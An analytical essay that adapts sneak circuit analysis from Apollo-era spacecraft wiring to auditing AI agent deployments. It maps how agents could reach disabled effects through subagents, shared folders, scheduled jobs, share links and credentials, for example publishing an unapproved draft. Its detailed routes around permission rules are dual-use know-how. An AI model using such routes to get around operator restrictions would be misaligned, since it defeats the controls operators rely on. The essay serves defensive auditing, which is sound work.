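# Finding unintended routes to disabled actions in AI agent tool and permission graphs

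## Disabled actions and the permissions that surround them

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that acts on its requests by reading and writing files, running programs, querying databases or sending messages. The operator, the company or person who deploys the agent, usually wants only some of these actions. Operators disable the others by removing a tool, writing a rule that blocks certain calls, or choosing a model whose training left out the relevant skill. Each measure blocks one way of getting a result, but an agent can sometimes get the same result by combining its remaining tools, even when every tool works as its maker intended.

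An effect is a change in the world that a rule is meant to allow or forbid, whichever tool causes it. A route is a sequence of steps by which an agent could cause an effect. A disabled action is an effect that the operator meant to prevent by removing a tool or denying a call. Some disabled actions still have routes, and the operator would like to know which ones.

### How an agent acts

A language model produces only text. According to Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". A second program, the host, runs the tools. The host sends the model the user's request and a description of each available tool and its inputs. The model replies in prose or with a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The host checks that request against its rules, runs the tool if the request passes, and adds the output to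 the conversation as text. The model then replies to the longer conversation, and the cycle repeats until it replies without requesting a tool.

Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on Claude Code, its coding agent, gives an example in which a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a login module. In its first reply, the model requests the test command, which returns three failures. In its second, it reads the module and its test file. In its third, it edits the module and reruns the tests, which pass. In its fourth, it reports the fix in one sentence. GitHub describes the same cycle for its own command-line agent.

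The model chose each step in that sequence after seeing the result of the last, so there was no script an operator could read to learn what the agent might do. The operator's main chance to intervene is the host's check, but it has gaps. Anthropic runs the calls for a few tools, including web search, on its own servers, and the operator's program usually sees those calls only after they have finished.

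Many tools also come from outside the host. The Model Context Protocol is an open standard for connecting agents to tools supplied by separate programs called servers. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing security policy and handling consent, and it keeps each server from seeing into the others. The standard requires hosts to obtain the user's consent before any tool call, but according to its specification, the protocol cannot enforce this itself. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

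### Subagents, credentials and surroundings

A list of an agent's tools understates what it can do, partly because it can hand work to other agents. A subagent is a second agent that takes over part of the task, works in its own conversation and returns only its final answer. In Claude Code, a subagent inherits most of the main agent's tools unless the operator restricts it. The operator can also connect a subagent to tool servers that the main agent lacks; in Anthropic's words, "The subagent gets the tools; the parent conversation doesn't." This is a sensible way to keep the main conversation uncluttered, but it means that the main agent may be able to use a subagent to cause effects that its own tools don't allow.

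A credential is a key or token that a service accepts as proof that a request is legitimate. Surapani and colleagues point out that the agent choosing an action, the user who asked for the work, the program holding the credential and the service receiving the request may be four different parties. A valid token doesn't show the service who originated the request. Security researchers call the resulting fault a confused deputy, in which an intermediary uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. An agent's access can also change during a task. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that long-running work may need additional privileges as new information comes in, and that the protocol's July 2026 revision tells clients to keep the scopes they requested earlier when they ask for more.

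An agent may also be able to alter files, settings, stored notes and other running programs. Claude Code can give a subagent a memory directory that persists across conversations, and the host copies the opening lines of the main memory file into the subagent's instructions each time it starts. What an agent writes in one conversation can therefore change what an agent does in a later one. According to Anthropic's documentation, turning on this memory also enables the tools for reading, writing and editing files, so an operator may grant file access without intending to.

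### Three places to disable a capability

The bluntest way to disable an action is to remove its tool from the list the model sees. In Claude Code, a deny rule that consists of a tool's bare name does this, and the model can no longer call the tool. The "allowed tools" setting only approves the listed tools in advance. Anthropic explains that unlisted tools remain available and that calls to them go on to the later checks. Operators can easily mistake this setting for one that removes every unlisted tool.

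Rules that deny individual calls are more selective. The tool stays visible to the model, and the host blocks only the calls that match a pattern. Claude Code first runs any checking scripts the operator has supplied, then applies deny rules, rules that require a human's approval, the session's general mode, and finally allow rules. A matching deny rule normally blocks the call, and a narrower allow rule cannot make an exception to it. Because the host enforces these rules, a prompt that persuades the model to attempt a denied call does not make the host permit it.

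So the enforcement is fairly solid, and the weak point is what the rules match. A rule about a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) matches the command's text, and Anthropic states that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". A rule against editing a folder covers the built-in file tools and the shell commands that the host recognises, but not a script that opens files directly. These rules are mostly tool-scoped, meaning that they block a tool or certain uses of it. An effect-scoped rule would forbid the effect through every tool.

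Operating systems can come closer to that with a sandbox, a set of limits enforced on a program and every process it starts, whatever the text of the command. A lecture at UT Austin separates what an agent can access from when it must ask, and shows settings for both in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The sandbox limits what the agent can access, but it doesn't cover every tool. University of Vermont guidance updated in August 2026 says that Claude Code's sandbox governs shell commands and their child processes but not the built-in tool for reading files. An operator who wants a file to stay unread needs both the sandbox and permission settings, because neither covers every way of reading it.

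The last place is the model itself. Skill with tools comes partly from training. Anthropic has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs that use the exact formats of a few common tools, and Claude uses these tools more reliably than custom equivalents. Developers can also keep material out of training or train the model to lose a skill. Knowledge or skill that such training was meant to take out is a removed ability, and whether it stays out after further training is a question for experiments on models. A disabled action is different because the model keeps the relevant knowledge. For example, a model that has lost its tool for deleting files still knows what deletion is and which other programs can delete files.

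### Permission and authority

The computer security paper *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) describes this gap by distinguishing a program's permissions from its authority. Permissions determine what a program may do to the objects it can access directly. Authority covers every effect the program can cause, directly or through permitted interactions with other programs. Miller and Shapiro adapted the distinction from Bishop and Snyder's work on how information moves through a protection system.

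Mark Miller's doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), gives the standard example. Bob has no permission to write to a computer's password file, but he has permission to talk to Alice, who can write to it and writes whatever he asks her to. Miller concludes that Bob therefore has authority to write to the file, although a search of Bob's permissions would never reveal it. That authority depends on both the arrangement of permissions and Alice's behaviour. If Alice refuses, Bob loses his authority even though every permission is still in place.

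Miller and Shapiro use the card game Solitaire as an example. The game needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a game to one file. On the operating systems of the time, it ran with all of its user's permissions, so it could have read the user's email and sold the interesting parts without breaking any rules. They insist that this is not a bug in the usual sense, because each operating system was "functioning as specified", and the specification allowed programs too much access.

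The same holds for an agent. An unintended route exists for every effect that is within the agent's authority but that the operator did not mean to grant. Removing a tool always shrinks the agent's permissions, but it removes an effect from the agent's authority only if every route to that effect ran through that tool.

Working out A exactly is hopeless in general, since it depends on what every program involved will go on to do. Miller's answer is to bracket it, in a chain where each set contains the one before:

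CP ⊆ EP ⊆ EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

CP is the set of current permissions, and EP is the set of permissions a program will eventually obtain. EA is the program's eventual authority, called A in the previous paragraph. TA is a bound computed from the map of permissions alone, assuming that every program does anything its permissions allow. BA is a tighter bound that accounts for how some of the programs actually behave. CP is trivial to look up, but Miller classes it as unsafe because it leaves out indirect access. TA is easy to compute and safe, because an effect missing from TA is certainly missing from EA. However, it produces false alarms, since it includes many effects that no program would produce. Miller prefers BA, the smallest of these sets that is both safe and tractable. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of permission,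 authority and their bounds for a small programming language.

Agents make BA harder to determine. An analyst can read an ordinary tool's code and count on it to refuse certain requests. A subagent is another language model, and nobody can tell from its code which requests it will refuse. A cautious analyst therefore assumes no refusals and uses TA for that part of the system, despite its false alarms.

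Software also normally has more authority than it needs. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro (2004), in *The Structure of Authority*, observe that common programming practice grants too much authority for the sake of functionality. *Paradigm Regained* shows how this happens by comparing two Unix commands that can copy a file. *cp* receives two file names as strings, so it needs the power to open any file the user might name. In the paper's example, *cat* receives two files that the user's shell has already opened, and needs access to nothing else. A tool call that passes a file name as a string resembles *cp*, because something with broad access has to turn the name into a file. That access is then available for every other name the model might supply.

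### Permitted alternatives and forbidden effects

A denied call does not normally end an agent's work. The model receives the rejection as the tool's result, and Anthropic reports that it typically tries another approach or says that it could not proceed. Trying another approach is a large part of what makes agents useful. If an operator disables web search to save money and the agent finds its answer in a manual already on the disk, nobody has reason to object. But trying another approach defeats the restriction when an operator blocks a file-sharing tool to keep customer records inside the company and the agent sends them out through another tool with an outside connection. In both cases, the host's log shows a denied call followed by a permitted one.

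The cases differ in whether the effect that the operator wanted to prevent still happened. In the first case that effect was spending, and the manual was a permitted alternative because the agent spent nothing on searches. In the second, the operator wanted to keep the records from leaving, but the second tool made that possible again, and they left.

Applying this test requires knowing the purpose of each rule, but permission files usually list only tools and patterns. The same rule against a delete command may exist to protect the files, or to push deletions into a version-control system where a colleague can undo them. Another way of deleting the files is a breach in the first case and what the operator wanted in the second. Searching the configuration can't settle which purpose applies, so the operator has to write down the forbidden effects before anyone can look for routes to them.

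Vendors already close some routes one at a time. Claude Code has a planning mode in which the agent explores and proposes while its edits wait for review. The host applies this mode to subagents too because, according to Anthropic, the agent could otherwise avoid the review by handing work to a subagent. A deny rule that names the whole shell tool also blocks the differently named shell tool in Cowork, a related Anthropic product, but rules that allow the shell do not carry over. In both cases the developers tied a rule to an effect instead of a name, but neither fix helps to find other routes.

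Electrical engineers developed sneak circuit analysis for a similar problem in spacecraft wiring. It searches a design for unintended current paths in circuits whose components all work as designed. Can this kind of search find the routes that restore forbidden effects before an agent does?

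## How engineers search circuits for unintended current paths

On 21 November 1960, NASA tried to launch Mercury-Redstone 1, an uncrewed test of the rocket and capsule that would later carry the first American astronauts. The engine ignited and then stopped. The rocket rose four or five inches and settled back onto its fins. The escape tower, a small rocket for pulling the capsule away from a failing booster, flew to 4,000 feet without the capsule. Three seconds later the capsule's parachutes began to come out and fell beside the booster, whose self-destruct system was still armed.

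Within two days, engineers at the launch site blamed a two-pronged plug in the booster's tail that pulled out as the rocket rose, according to NASA's *MR-1*, a chapter of the agency's history of the project. Their explanation involved no broken part. One prong came out about half an inch before the other, and on this flight the gap lasted 21 milliseconds, long enough for a relay, a switch worked by an electromagnet, to close and send the normal engine cutoff signal. Redstone missiles were lighter than the Mercury version and accelerated faster, so the gap had been too short for the relay to react. Checkout tests could not reveal the fault because it occurred only when the booster had lost its electrical ground.

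Boeing's *Sneak Circuit Analysis Handbook* (1970), written for the Apollo programme, contains a circuit that closely matches the accident. The handbook does not name the flight, and its circuit has two separate umbilicals (cables that connect a rocket to the launch pad until liftoff) where the history describes two prongs. Power runs through an "engine on" coil to a junction, N1, and then through the first umbilical to ground. An "engine cutoff" coil connects N1 to another junction, N2, and the second umbilical connects N2 to an abort switch. Setting the switch to abort sends current from N2 through the cutoff coil to N1 and on to ground, which stops the engine. Otherwise, the switch connects N2 to ground so that stray voltage on the line cannot stop the engine.

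If the first umbilical comes out slightly before the second, current arriving at N1 can no longer reach ground there. It can still run backwards through the cutoff coil to N2, then down the second umbilical and into the safety ground, which engineers had added to prevent accidental aborts. This current activates the cutoff relay, which stops the engine and causes an accidental abort.

Before the next attempt, NASA added a ground cable long enough to stay connected until every plug had pulled out. Engineers also altered the booster so that a cutoff signal could reach the capsule only after 130 seconds of thrust, shortly before the normal cutoff at 140 seconds. The cable removed one path, and the time limit protected the capsule from early cutoff signals produced by any path.

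Engineers call unintended current paths sneak paths. Ordinary engineering checks are poor at finding them. Failure analysis examines the effects of broken parts, but a sneak path can occur when every part works. Testing mostly confirms that a system responds properly to proper inputs, and engineers can seldom try every combination. Naval Sea Systems Command's *Contracting and Management Guide for Sneak Circuit Analysis (SCA)* (1980) describes a car radio that comes on in time with the flashing brake lights, but only when the ignition is off, the radio switch is on, the driver is pressing the brake pedal and the hazard lights are running.

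### From wire lists to network trees

Boeing began a systematic search of Apollo's wiring in early 1968, without an accurate definition of the faults it was looking for. The analysts studied known cases, noticed that they tended to occur in a few recognisable wiring arrangements, and built the method around those arrangements.

Analysts begin by collecting the detailed schematics of each electronics box, the lists of wires that join the boxes, and the manuals that explain how people operate the system. They prefer not to rely on the overview drawings that engineers use to understand a whole system. People derive those drawings by hand from manufacturing data, and Boeing warned that even slight errors or omitted changes in them could completely invalidate an analysis. Wire lists are better evidence because factories build the cables from them. Naval Sea Systems Command says the aim is to find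 faults in the system as built, "not as the system designers might think it is built". A later change to the connections invalidates the earlier analysis, so analysts need to be told promptly of every change.

Engineers next divide the system into pieces small enough to study. Boeing used four tiers. The top tier runs from the power sources to the main distribution lines and contains no loads (a load is anything that uses current, such as a lamp or a motor). The second tier contains the circuits that carry primary power to loads, the third contains the circuits that run on converted power, and the fourth contains the signal circuits for control, display and recording. The team left out logic circuits synchronised by timing pulses.

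For each piece, the analyst draws a network tree with power at the top and ground at the bottom. The tree shows the power sources, junctions, switches, diodes (which let current through in one direction only), loads and grounds. It keeps every connection but omits most wiring details and part names, so a circuit spread over many pages can fit on one small sheet. The analyst draws plugs that disconnect during normal operation as switches. Without this convention, an analyst could have drawn the Mercury-Redstone circuit accurately and still missed the fault, because a plug caused it.

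The analyst first draws every switch as closed in all its positions at once. No real switch can be in its normal and emergency positions together, so the tree includes some paths that could never carry current, but it also includes every path in the wiring that could. That completeness also matters when searching permissions instead of wires. A relay's coil may sit in one tree and the contacts it operates in another, with no wire between them, so the analyst links the two trees by treating that relationship as an extra branch.

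### Topographs and clues

The analyst then breaks each tree into topographs, the basic wiring patterns that recur in every circuit. NASA's *Sneak Circuit Analysis Guideline for Electromechanical Systems* (1995) lists five. Each pattern has a set of clues, which are questions drawn from past faults. The table gives an illustrative question for each pattern.

| Topograph | What it connects | A typical question |
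|---|---|---|
| Single line | One source to one ground, with no junction | Does the switch's label cover everything it controls? |
| Power dome | Several sources to one junction | Can switching join two sources at different voltages? |
| Ground dome | One junction to several grounds | Can the grounds sit at different voltages? |
| Combination dome | Several sources and several grounds to one junction | Can switching tie sources or grounds together? |
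| H pattern | Two power-to-ground lines to each other, through a crossbar | Can current reverse through the crossbar? |

The H pattern causes the most trouble, and NASA's guideline attributes almost half of all critical sneak circuits to it. In the simpler patterns, each branch always leads either towards power or towards ground, regardless of the switch positions. The crossbar of an H can lead towards either, depending on which switches are open, so current may run through it in a direction the designer never considered. The cutoff coil in the Mercury-Redstone circuit is in the crossbar of an H. According to NASA, H patterns also usually contain more sources, returns, loads and switches than the others, so more can go wrong. The clue list for the H pattern has more than 60 questions.

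Boeing sorted the faults that these questions uncover into four classes. A sneak path lets current flow along an unexpected route. Sneak timing causes or prevents an event at the wrong moment. In one example, two independent controls send a motor opposing commands, and the motor switch keeps cycling back and forth. A sneak indication is a false or ambiguous display, such as a lamp that lights when either of two valves closes and so cannot confirm that both have. A sneak label leads someone to operate the wrong control. In Boeing's example, each circuit breaker in a set is labeled with one function, although any of them can power the whole tree.

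The classes overlap. The Mercury-Redstone fault, for example, needed both an unintended path and bad timing. The scheme includes indications and labels because Boeing counted the operator as part of the circuit. If stray current lights an abort lamp, the person who reacts to it may cause the damage.

Contractors treated their clue lists as trade secrets, but the European space industry has published one. *Sneak analysis* (2010), from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), gives each clue a number, a question, the types of component it applies to and an explanation of the fault behind it. One question is whether a voltage regulator is protected against reverse voltage, with an explanation of how a short circuit at its input could destroy it. The component types form a hierarchy, so a question about transistors applies to every kind of transistor. An analyst who learns of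 a new fault can easily extend the list by adding one question for a whole family of parts.

### Ruling out impossible switch settings

Drawing every switch closed produces false alarms, which the analyst then has to remove. Boeing had its analysts copy each tree once for each mode in which the crew would operate the system, such as normal, backup or emergency, and set the switches on each copy to match. It warned them, in capital letters, not to try every combination of switch positions. The analyst then went through the junctions in order, asked the clue questions about each, and checked that current flowed only as the designers had intended. Finally, the analyst checked the links between trees, where one circuit's behaviour depends on another's.

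Jeff Miller's *Sneak Circuit Analysis for the Common Man* (1989), a report for the US Air Force, gives the example of an aircraft cargo door. The normal door switch gets its power through a contact that closes when the landing gear is down, so it cannot open the door in flight. An emergency switch bypasses that restriction. Suppose the gear is up and someone has left the normal switch closed, which by itself does nothing. When a crew member closes the emergency switch, current reaches the door as intended, but it also runs back through the normal switch and lowers the landing gear.

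Each switch worked as its designer intended when used alone, and the fault is hard to see in the original schematic. Redrawing the circuit as a network tree shows that it forms an H, and asking the standard question about reverse current reveals the problem. Adding a single diode beside the normal switch fixes it.

A path that remains after this screening is still unconfirmed. NASA instructs analysts to check it against the latest drawings and the equipment as built. The analyst then reports its effect on the whole system and recommends a correction.

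### What the path-tracing program did

Tracing wires from page to page was the most tedious part of the work, and Boeing wrote a computer program to do it. The inputs were tapes of the wire lists, plus punched cards on which staff had recorded the connections inside each piece of equipment. Each entry gave the two ends of one stretch of conductor. The program merged these records, joined the stretches wherever they met and searched for complete circuits. It also reported wires that led nowhere, and in the process Boeing found many errors in the schematics.

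The program supplied all the paths as lists. One report listed the junctions in a tree and their connections. Others listed the switches, loads, diodes and end points, and a cross-reference matched relay coils to their contacts. People then sketched the trees by hand from these lists, labelled them, compared them with the schematics and drew the operating modes. They also applied the clues themselves and decided which paths mattered.

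Later tools automated more of the screening. Public Domain Aeronautical Software describes a program that also starts with the switches closed but reports only paths that meet a test based on opposing power and ground. This leaves far fewer paths to review, but an analyst still has to discard those that no real switch setting could turn on and work out what the others would do. Naval Sea Systems Command thought software could take over some of the search but "never all". An analyst needs to understand how the system operates to tell a real fault from the many candidates the procedure flags.

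### Results and costs

In its first two years, the Apollo analysis found more than 60 sneak circuits. Boeing reported that changes to crew procedures could prevent most of them, so relatively few required new wiring. On Skylab, the space station that followed, analysts found 44 sneak circuits, along with unnecessary components and documentation errors, according to NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1993).

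These counts are good evidence that the method finds real faults in designs that other engineers have already reviewed, but weaker evidence of how well it does so, because neither comes with the number of false alarms or missed faults. Naval Sea Systems Command considered it virtually impossible to establish whether an analysis had found nearly everything. Boeing was also reporting on its own work when it called the analysis "expensive, but worthwhile". It argued that a single sneak circuit can cost more than the entire search, which is plausible for a crewed spacecraft but less so for most other equipment.

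Naval Sea Systems Command used past contracts for the NASA-derived method to estimate the following costs for a sample system, in 1979 dollars.

| Part type | Cost per part | Number of parts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistors, capacitors, coils | $29 | 400 | $11,600 |
| Relays, transistors, switches | $79 | 200 | $15,800 |
| Small integrated circuits | $164 | 150 | $24,600 |
| Medium integrated circuits | $284 | 100 | $28,400 |
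| Large integrated circuits | $468 | 50 | $23,400 |
| All parts | | 900 | $103,800 |

The guide gives the total as 1,000 parts, but its quantities add up to 900. Costs rose roughly in line with the number of parts, except for systems with fewer than about 300 parts, for which Naval Sea Systems Command suggested a flat $30,000, give or take $20,000. None of the contracts behind these figures had gone through competitive bidding, and the guide expresses hope that competition would lower prices.

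Prices this high confined the method to critical equipment. Naval Sea Systems Command considered it clearly mandatory for crewed spaceflight, nuclear power plant controls and nuclear missiles, and a matter of judgement almost everywhere else. It encouraged buyers to save money by analysing only the connections between subsystems, or only the most critical subsystems, but admitted that either shortcut misses some faults. Fifteen years later, NASA still advised using the method only where the potential for a hazard was high.

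Timing also affects cost. Analysts who start too early study a design that is still changing, but every correction requires expensive rework if they start too late. NASA preferred to begin before the critical design review, the last major check before manufacture, even though analysts cannot finish until the drawings are final.

### What the search misses

The clues come from past faults, so the method is best at finding faults of a known kind. A path with an unfamiliar cause may appear in the network tree without any clue prompting analysts to question it. Other faults do not appear in the tree at all. Naval Sea Systems Command mentions an amplifier that starts to oscillate because of stray capacitance, a small electrical coupling between nearby parts. The drawings do not show this coupling, so a search of them will not find it.

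The method also assumes that every part works, which keeps the search manageable but means the analysis cannot replace a study of component failures. The results depend on who does the analysis. In 1980 there was no government-approved procedure, and contractors differed in their training, software and clues. A short list of faults could mean that the design was good or that the analysts were careless, so Naval Sea Systems Command told buyers to insist on seeing the worksheets and network trees.

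Jeff Miller thought engineers would do better to avoid sneak paths in the first place, and his report offers design rules for non-specialists. One is to give each load a single source and a single ground return, which prevents most of the troublesome patterns. Another is to keep switches and fuses out of the ground side of a circuit. He judged these rules the most cost-effective part of his procedure, though no substitute for a full analysis late in development. They sacrifice some flexibility, since designers often have good reasons for wanting a second power source. Where they need one, he recommended isolating the sources with diodes or relays.

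In 1996, Price, Snooke and Landry described a way to automate sneak identification by simulating the circuit. Their approach compares the functions a circuit performs under different switch settings with those its designers intended. It depends less on a library of past faults than on a clear statement of what the designers wanted, which someone has to write.

### Beyond wiring

The method spread to other fields quite early. In *Sneak circuit analysis of instrumentation and control systems*, Rankin and Williams (1974) drew on Boeing's NASA projects to argue that it would suit industrial control systems, which also rely on relays, switches and interlocks. This was a small step, since the method was still being applied to electrical systems.

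Adapting the method to software was a larger change. A program has no current, but analysts can draw its possible sequences of instructions as a flow diagram. They found that diagrams containing known faults tended to share certain shapes, much as circuits do, and they wrote new clues for those shapes. Naval Sea Systems Command put the cost at about $10 per machine-level instruction and the practical limit for analysis by hand at 300 to 500 statements. It expected the analysis to find faults such as loops that never finish and code that can never run. The guide gives no count of faults found in software to compare with the Apollo and Skylab figures. It also acknowledges that good coding practice, modern compilers and independent checking reduce the need for the analysis.

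The original technique was also harder to apply to digital hardware, because a circuit with memory can have too many states for an analyst to think through. Contractors therefore added logic simulators and traced signals through the circuit, because this revealed more than tracing current from power to ground.

The European standard *Sneak analysis* (ECSS, 1997) describes the most general version of the search. It defines a sneak circuit as an unexpected path for "mass, energy, data or logical sequence", which covers fuel in a pipe and commands in a program as well as current in a wire. The analyst looks for paths between sources, which hold the mass, energy or data, and targets, which could cause harm if wrongly activated or disabled. The analyst picks a target, writes down an undesired relationship between it and a source, and then traces every path that could produce that relationship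 in each operating mode. This procedure requires the analyst to name the harm before searching, whereas Boeing's analysts had looked for suspicious patterns and then worked out what harm they might do.

The analyst derives the questions from the intended behaviour. If a target should be on only when two sources are both on, the analyst asks whether it could be on with only the first source on, with only the second, or with neither, and whether it could be off when both are on. This produces a complete set of questions without any record of past faults, but the number of combinations doubles with every source or target added, so ten of each give more than a million. ECSS therefore advises analysts to concentrate on the most critical targets and the sources that could affect them.

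Where software controls equipment, the analyst works backwards from a command, such as one that opens a valve, to the inputs that could lead to it, recording every condition the path requires. If the conditions contradict each other, or no operating mode allows them, the analyst abandons the path. The conditions on the remaining paths are the circumstances in which the software could open the valve at the wrong time.

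ECSS recommended against applying the method to software-only systems that must already undergo inspection and both static and dynamic analysis (examining the code and running it). It also expected little from path analysis when a system is so complicated that analysts have to draw parts of it as black boxes, and gave a pair of microprocessors as an example. The standard's bibliography lists European trials on satellite equipment and hydraulic systems, but it gives no totals of faults found.

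The method is still available to space engineers, mostly as guidance. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics issued a standard, *Performance-Based Sneak Circuit Analysis (SCA) Requirements*, in 2009. In Europe, ECSS turned its standard into a non-binding memorandum in 2010 and reconfirmed it in December 2022. The memorandum includes clue lists for electronics, hydraulics and the programming language Ada.

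Paul Baybutt, a specialist in industrial process safety, applied the idea to security. His sneak path security analysis is a method for finding ways an attacker could get around the protections of an industrial control system. Unlikely paths deserve more weight in this setting. A circuit fault that needs four switches in unusual positions may never occur by chance, so a safety engineer on a tight budget might reasonably leave it until last, but an attacker who knows about the path can set the switches on purpose.

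## Drawing an agent deployment as a graph

The definition of sneak circuit analysis covers more than wiring. A Naval Sea Systems Command guide defines a network as any group of connected elements meant to perform a function, and the possible elements include program instructions, operator actions and procedures. An agent with its tools, credentials and subagents fits that description. In the same guide, the command told buyers to judge any new variant of the method by either its demonstrated effectiveness in similar cases or its expected benefit in the case at hand. There seem to be no similar cases for agents yet. Two searches of preprints and two of the wider web in December 2026 found no application of sneak analysis to AI agents, though they could have missed private work inside a company or a paper that uses another name for the idea.

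The nearest precedent is Paul Baybutt's *Sneak Path Security Analysis (SPSA) for Industrial Cyber Security* (2003), which describes a method for industrial plants. Analysts draw a plant's computer networks, list possible attackers as sources and valuable equipment or data as targets, and trace the paths between them. Passwords, encryption and firewalls are barriers along a path. None of the method's nine steps uses topographs or clues. An agent deployment needs a more detailed drawing than a network diagram, because the connections that matter are permissions, shared files and messages.

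### Seven facts about a missing publish tool

Suppose a company uses an agent to help write articles for its website. The operator has removed the agent's publish tool, because no draft should become readable outside the company until a person has approved it. Making a draft public is now a disabled action. Seven facts describe what is left:

1. The agent can read the draft.
2. The agent can write to a notes folder.
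3. The agent can message an editor subagent.
4. The agent can export files.
5. The agent can create share links, which let other people open a file.
6. A nightly job copies the notes folder to a public site.
7. The editor may publish.

The first five facts come from the agent's own tool list, and an operator who checked that list would find no tool for publishing. The nightly job is in a server's schedule, and the editor's permission is in another agent's configuration. Different people may maintain the tool list, the schedule and the configuration.

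No single fact makes the draft public. An analyst needs rules that state what follows when several facts hold together.

| If all of these hold | Then |
|---|---|
| The agent can read the draft and write to the notes folder | The draft can be in the notes folder |
| The draft is in the notes folder, and a job copies that folder to a public site | The draft is public |
| The agent can read the draft and message the editor | The editor can have the draft and a request to publish it |
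| The editor has the draft and the request, may publish, and does not refuse | The draft is public |
| The agent can read the draft and export files | The draft can exist as an exported file |
| The exported file exists, the agent can create a link to it, and outsiders can open the link | The draft is public |

Rules with several preconditions work better here than arrows from each thing to the next, because a rule applies only when all its preconditions hold. Suppose the operator also takes away the agent's access to the draft. A search that follows arrows would still go from the agent to the notes folder and on to the public site, and would report a route for a document that the agent can no longer copy. Circuits behave similarly. The cargo door fault, for instance, needed two closed switches and raised landing gear.

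The seven facts leave out two of the preconditions, that outsiders can open a share link and that the editor will comply. The operator can look up the share-link setting. No setting shows whether the editor would refuse, so the analyst assumes that it complies.

### From configuration to nodes and edges

The parts of a circuit have rough counterparts in an agent deployment.

| In a circuit | In an agent deployment | How to draw it |
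|---|---|---|
| Power source | Credential, with the account behind it | Node |
| Load | Effect | Node |
| Ground | Place where the effect lands, such as a public site | Node |
| Wire | Tool connection, file access or message channel | Edge |
| Diode | One-way flow, such as read-only access | Edge in one direction |
| Switch | Permission check | Node placed on an edge |
| Relay coil and contacts | Scheduled job or trigger | Rule |
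| As-built wiring | Configuration that the host and services enforce | Evidence for everything above |

Ground is the loosest match. Current needs a complete path back to its source, but an effect needs no return path.

The analyst makes each tool a node and uses its description for a first guess at its effects. A tool's credential is often stored with the tool, where the agent can't see it. The analyst therefore connects the credential to the tool and the tool to the service, which shows that the agent can use the credential's permissions without holding the credential. A data store gets separate edges for reading and writing, because a route may depend on who can read what someone else wrote. A right to delegate is an edge between two agents, and it carries both documents and requests.

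An analyst can draw a deny rule as a guard on an edge or by leaving the edge out, depending on how the rule works. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which describes a program that builds graphs from agents' source code, has a convenient notation for guarded transfers. The notation represents each possible transfer as an agent *a*, a guard *g*, and a target *t*, which is a tool or another agent. An empty symbol replaces *g* if nothing guards the transfer. A check that asks for human approval, or blocks calls matching some pattern, is a guard. If the operator has removed a tool altogether, the analyst leaves out the edge.

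The guard must match what the host enforces, which may differ from what the operator meant. If a rule against editing a folder doesn't cover scripts that open files directly, the analyst puts a guard on the file tools' edges and leaves the script's edge unguarded. An analyst who worked from the operator's summary of the rules would repeat the mistake Boeing warned about with overview drawings.

Scheduled jobs are easy to leave out of the graph because the agent doesn't call them. The nightly job runs under its own account and processes whatever is in the folder. The analyst has to add a rule for it, much as Boeing added a branch to link a relay's coil to its contacts.

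In the first drawing, the analyst treats every conditional check as passing, just as circuit analysts draw every switch closed. Similarly, Wang and colleagues' graph includes every transfer that the program permits, because nobody can predict which tools a model will call. The analyst can later discard combinations that could never occur.

### The five patterns with agents in them

All five topographs have plausible counterparts in agent graphs. The questions in this table are illustrative, because nobody has yet used past faults to compile a clue list for agents.

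| Topograph | In an agent deployment | A question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | One credential, one tool, one destination | Does the tool's name cover everything it does? |
| Power dome | Several agents or credentials leading to one tool | Does a weak caller get the use of a strong credential? |
| Ground dome | One tool or store leading to several destinations | Do all the destinations have the same readers? |
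| Combination dome | Several agents and several destinations meeting at one service | Can one agent's content reach a destination meant for another's? |
| H pattern | Two separate lines joined by a shared store or agent | Can content cross from one line to the other, and in which direction? |

The notes folder in the example is the crossbar of an H. One line runs from the agent's account to its working files, and the other from the nightly job's account to the public site. Each line makes sense alone, because the agent needs somewhere to keep notes and the people who run the site want their published notes to stay current. The folder belongs to both lines, so content can cross from the first to the second. If the site's staff also leave files in the folder, content can cross the other way, like reverse current in a circuit, and the agent may read it as instructions.

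A shared agent, such as the editor, can also form a crossbar. The editor takes requests from the agent and perhaps from human staff, and it can publish for either. Wang and colleagues' illustration contains another H, although they don't call it one. A research agent with a web search tool and an operations agent with an email tool share one stored session. The email tool requires approval, but text can pass between the two agents through the session without it.

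NASA found that H patterns cause the most trouble in electrical systems, but there is no comparable count for agents. Shared stores and shared subagents are still a sensible place to start looking, because the designer of each side may know little about the other.

### What published graphs include

Several research groups have drawn graphs of agents, mostly to trace attacks. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes one of the most detailed, Agent-BOM (for "bill of materials"). Its static layer contains agents, code, models, prompts, tools, skills and long-term memory. Its runtime layer contains the goals, context, reasoning, decisions, actions and observations of a run. The edges have types such as *loads_tool*, *delegates_to*, *writes_to* and *shares_memory_with*, and labels record details such as where content came from and whether a user confirmed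 an action. An auditor starts at a suspicious node, traces back to its origin and forward to its consequences, and then checks the path against a rule.

The static layer is close to what a sneak search needs. The runtime layer is less useful because it records only what the agent has already done, so it misses routes that no agent has taken. It also depends on good logging. If a framework doesn't log reads from memory, for example, those edges will be missing, as Li, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

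Another difficulty is that Agent-BOM's rule template looks for an anomaly, a suspicious source and a realised harm on the same path. The nightly job could publish the draft without any suspicious source, because every part would be working as designed. The design lets analysts add a rule for this case, but they would have to know that they needed it.

Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping two separate graphs: a delegation graph, which records who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and a provenance graph, which records where content came from and where it can flow. They separate the two because the same tool can play a different part in each. For example, an agent needs authority to read an email inbox, but the inbox is also a source of text from strangers. They would evaluate both graphs together at each tool call.

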